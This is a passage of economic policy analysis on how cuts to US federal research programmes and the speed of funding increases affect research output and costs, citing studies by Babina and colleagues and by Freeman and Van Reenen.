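If the money comes from other programmes, the effect depends on how the government spreads the cuts. Taking it all from one $250 million programme would cut that programme by 40%, just enough to resemble the cuts that Babina and colleagues studied. Their estimates imply that, for every 1,000 professors, students and other staff who mainly depended on such a programme, basic publications would fall from about 85 a year to 63, while publications that patents later cite would rise from about 43 to 55.

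Taking the same sum from $10 billion of programmes would be a 1% cut, and the study provides no good way to predict the effect of that. NSF's 40% reduction for the social sciences between 2024 and 2026 is as deep as the cuts in the study, but it covers a whole group of subjects, so social scientists would have fewer other federal programmes to turn to. Fewer companies may also be willing to fund their work than fund biologists' work.

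The speed of a surge also matters because rapid growth means training people and equipping laboratories in a hurry. In *Be Careful What You Wish For*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Freeman and Van Reenen note that economists often assume such costs rise with the square of the growth rate. If so, adding $100 million in one year costs 100², or 10,000 units, while adding $20 million a year for five years costs 5 × 20², or 2,000. Nobody has established that research costs follow this exact curve, but the slower plan would still cost less if they rise more than proportionally with growth. Waiting five years for COVID-19 research in 2020 would have been absurd, but governments had much less reason to hurry when they expanded nanotechnology research.
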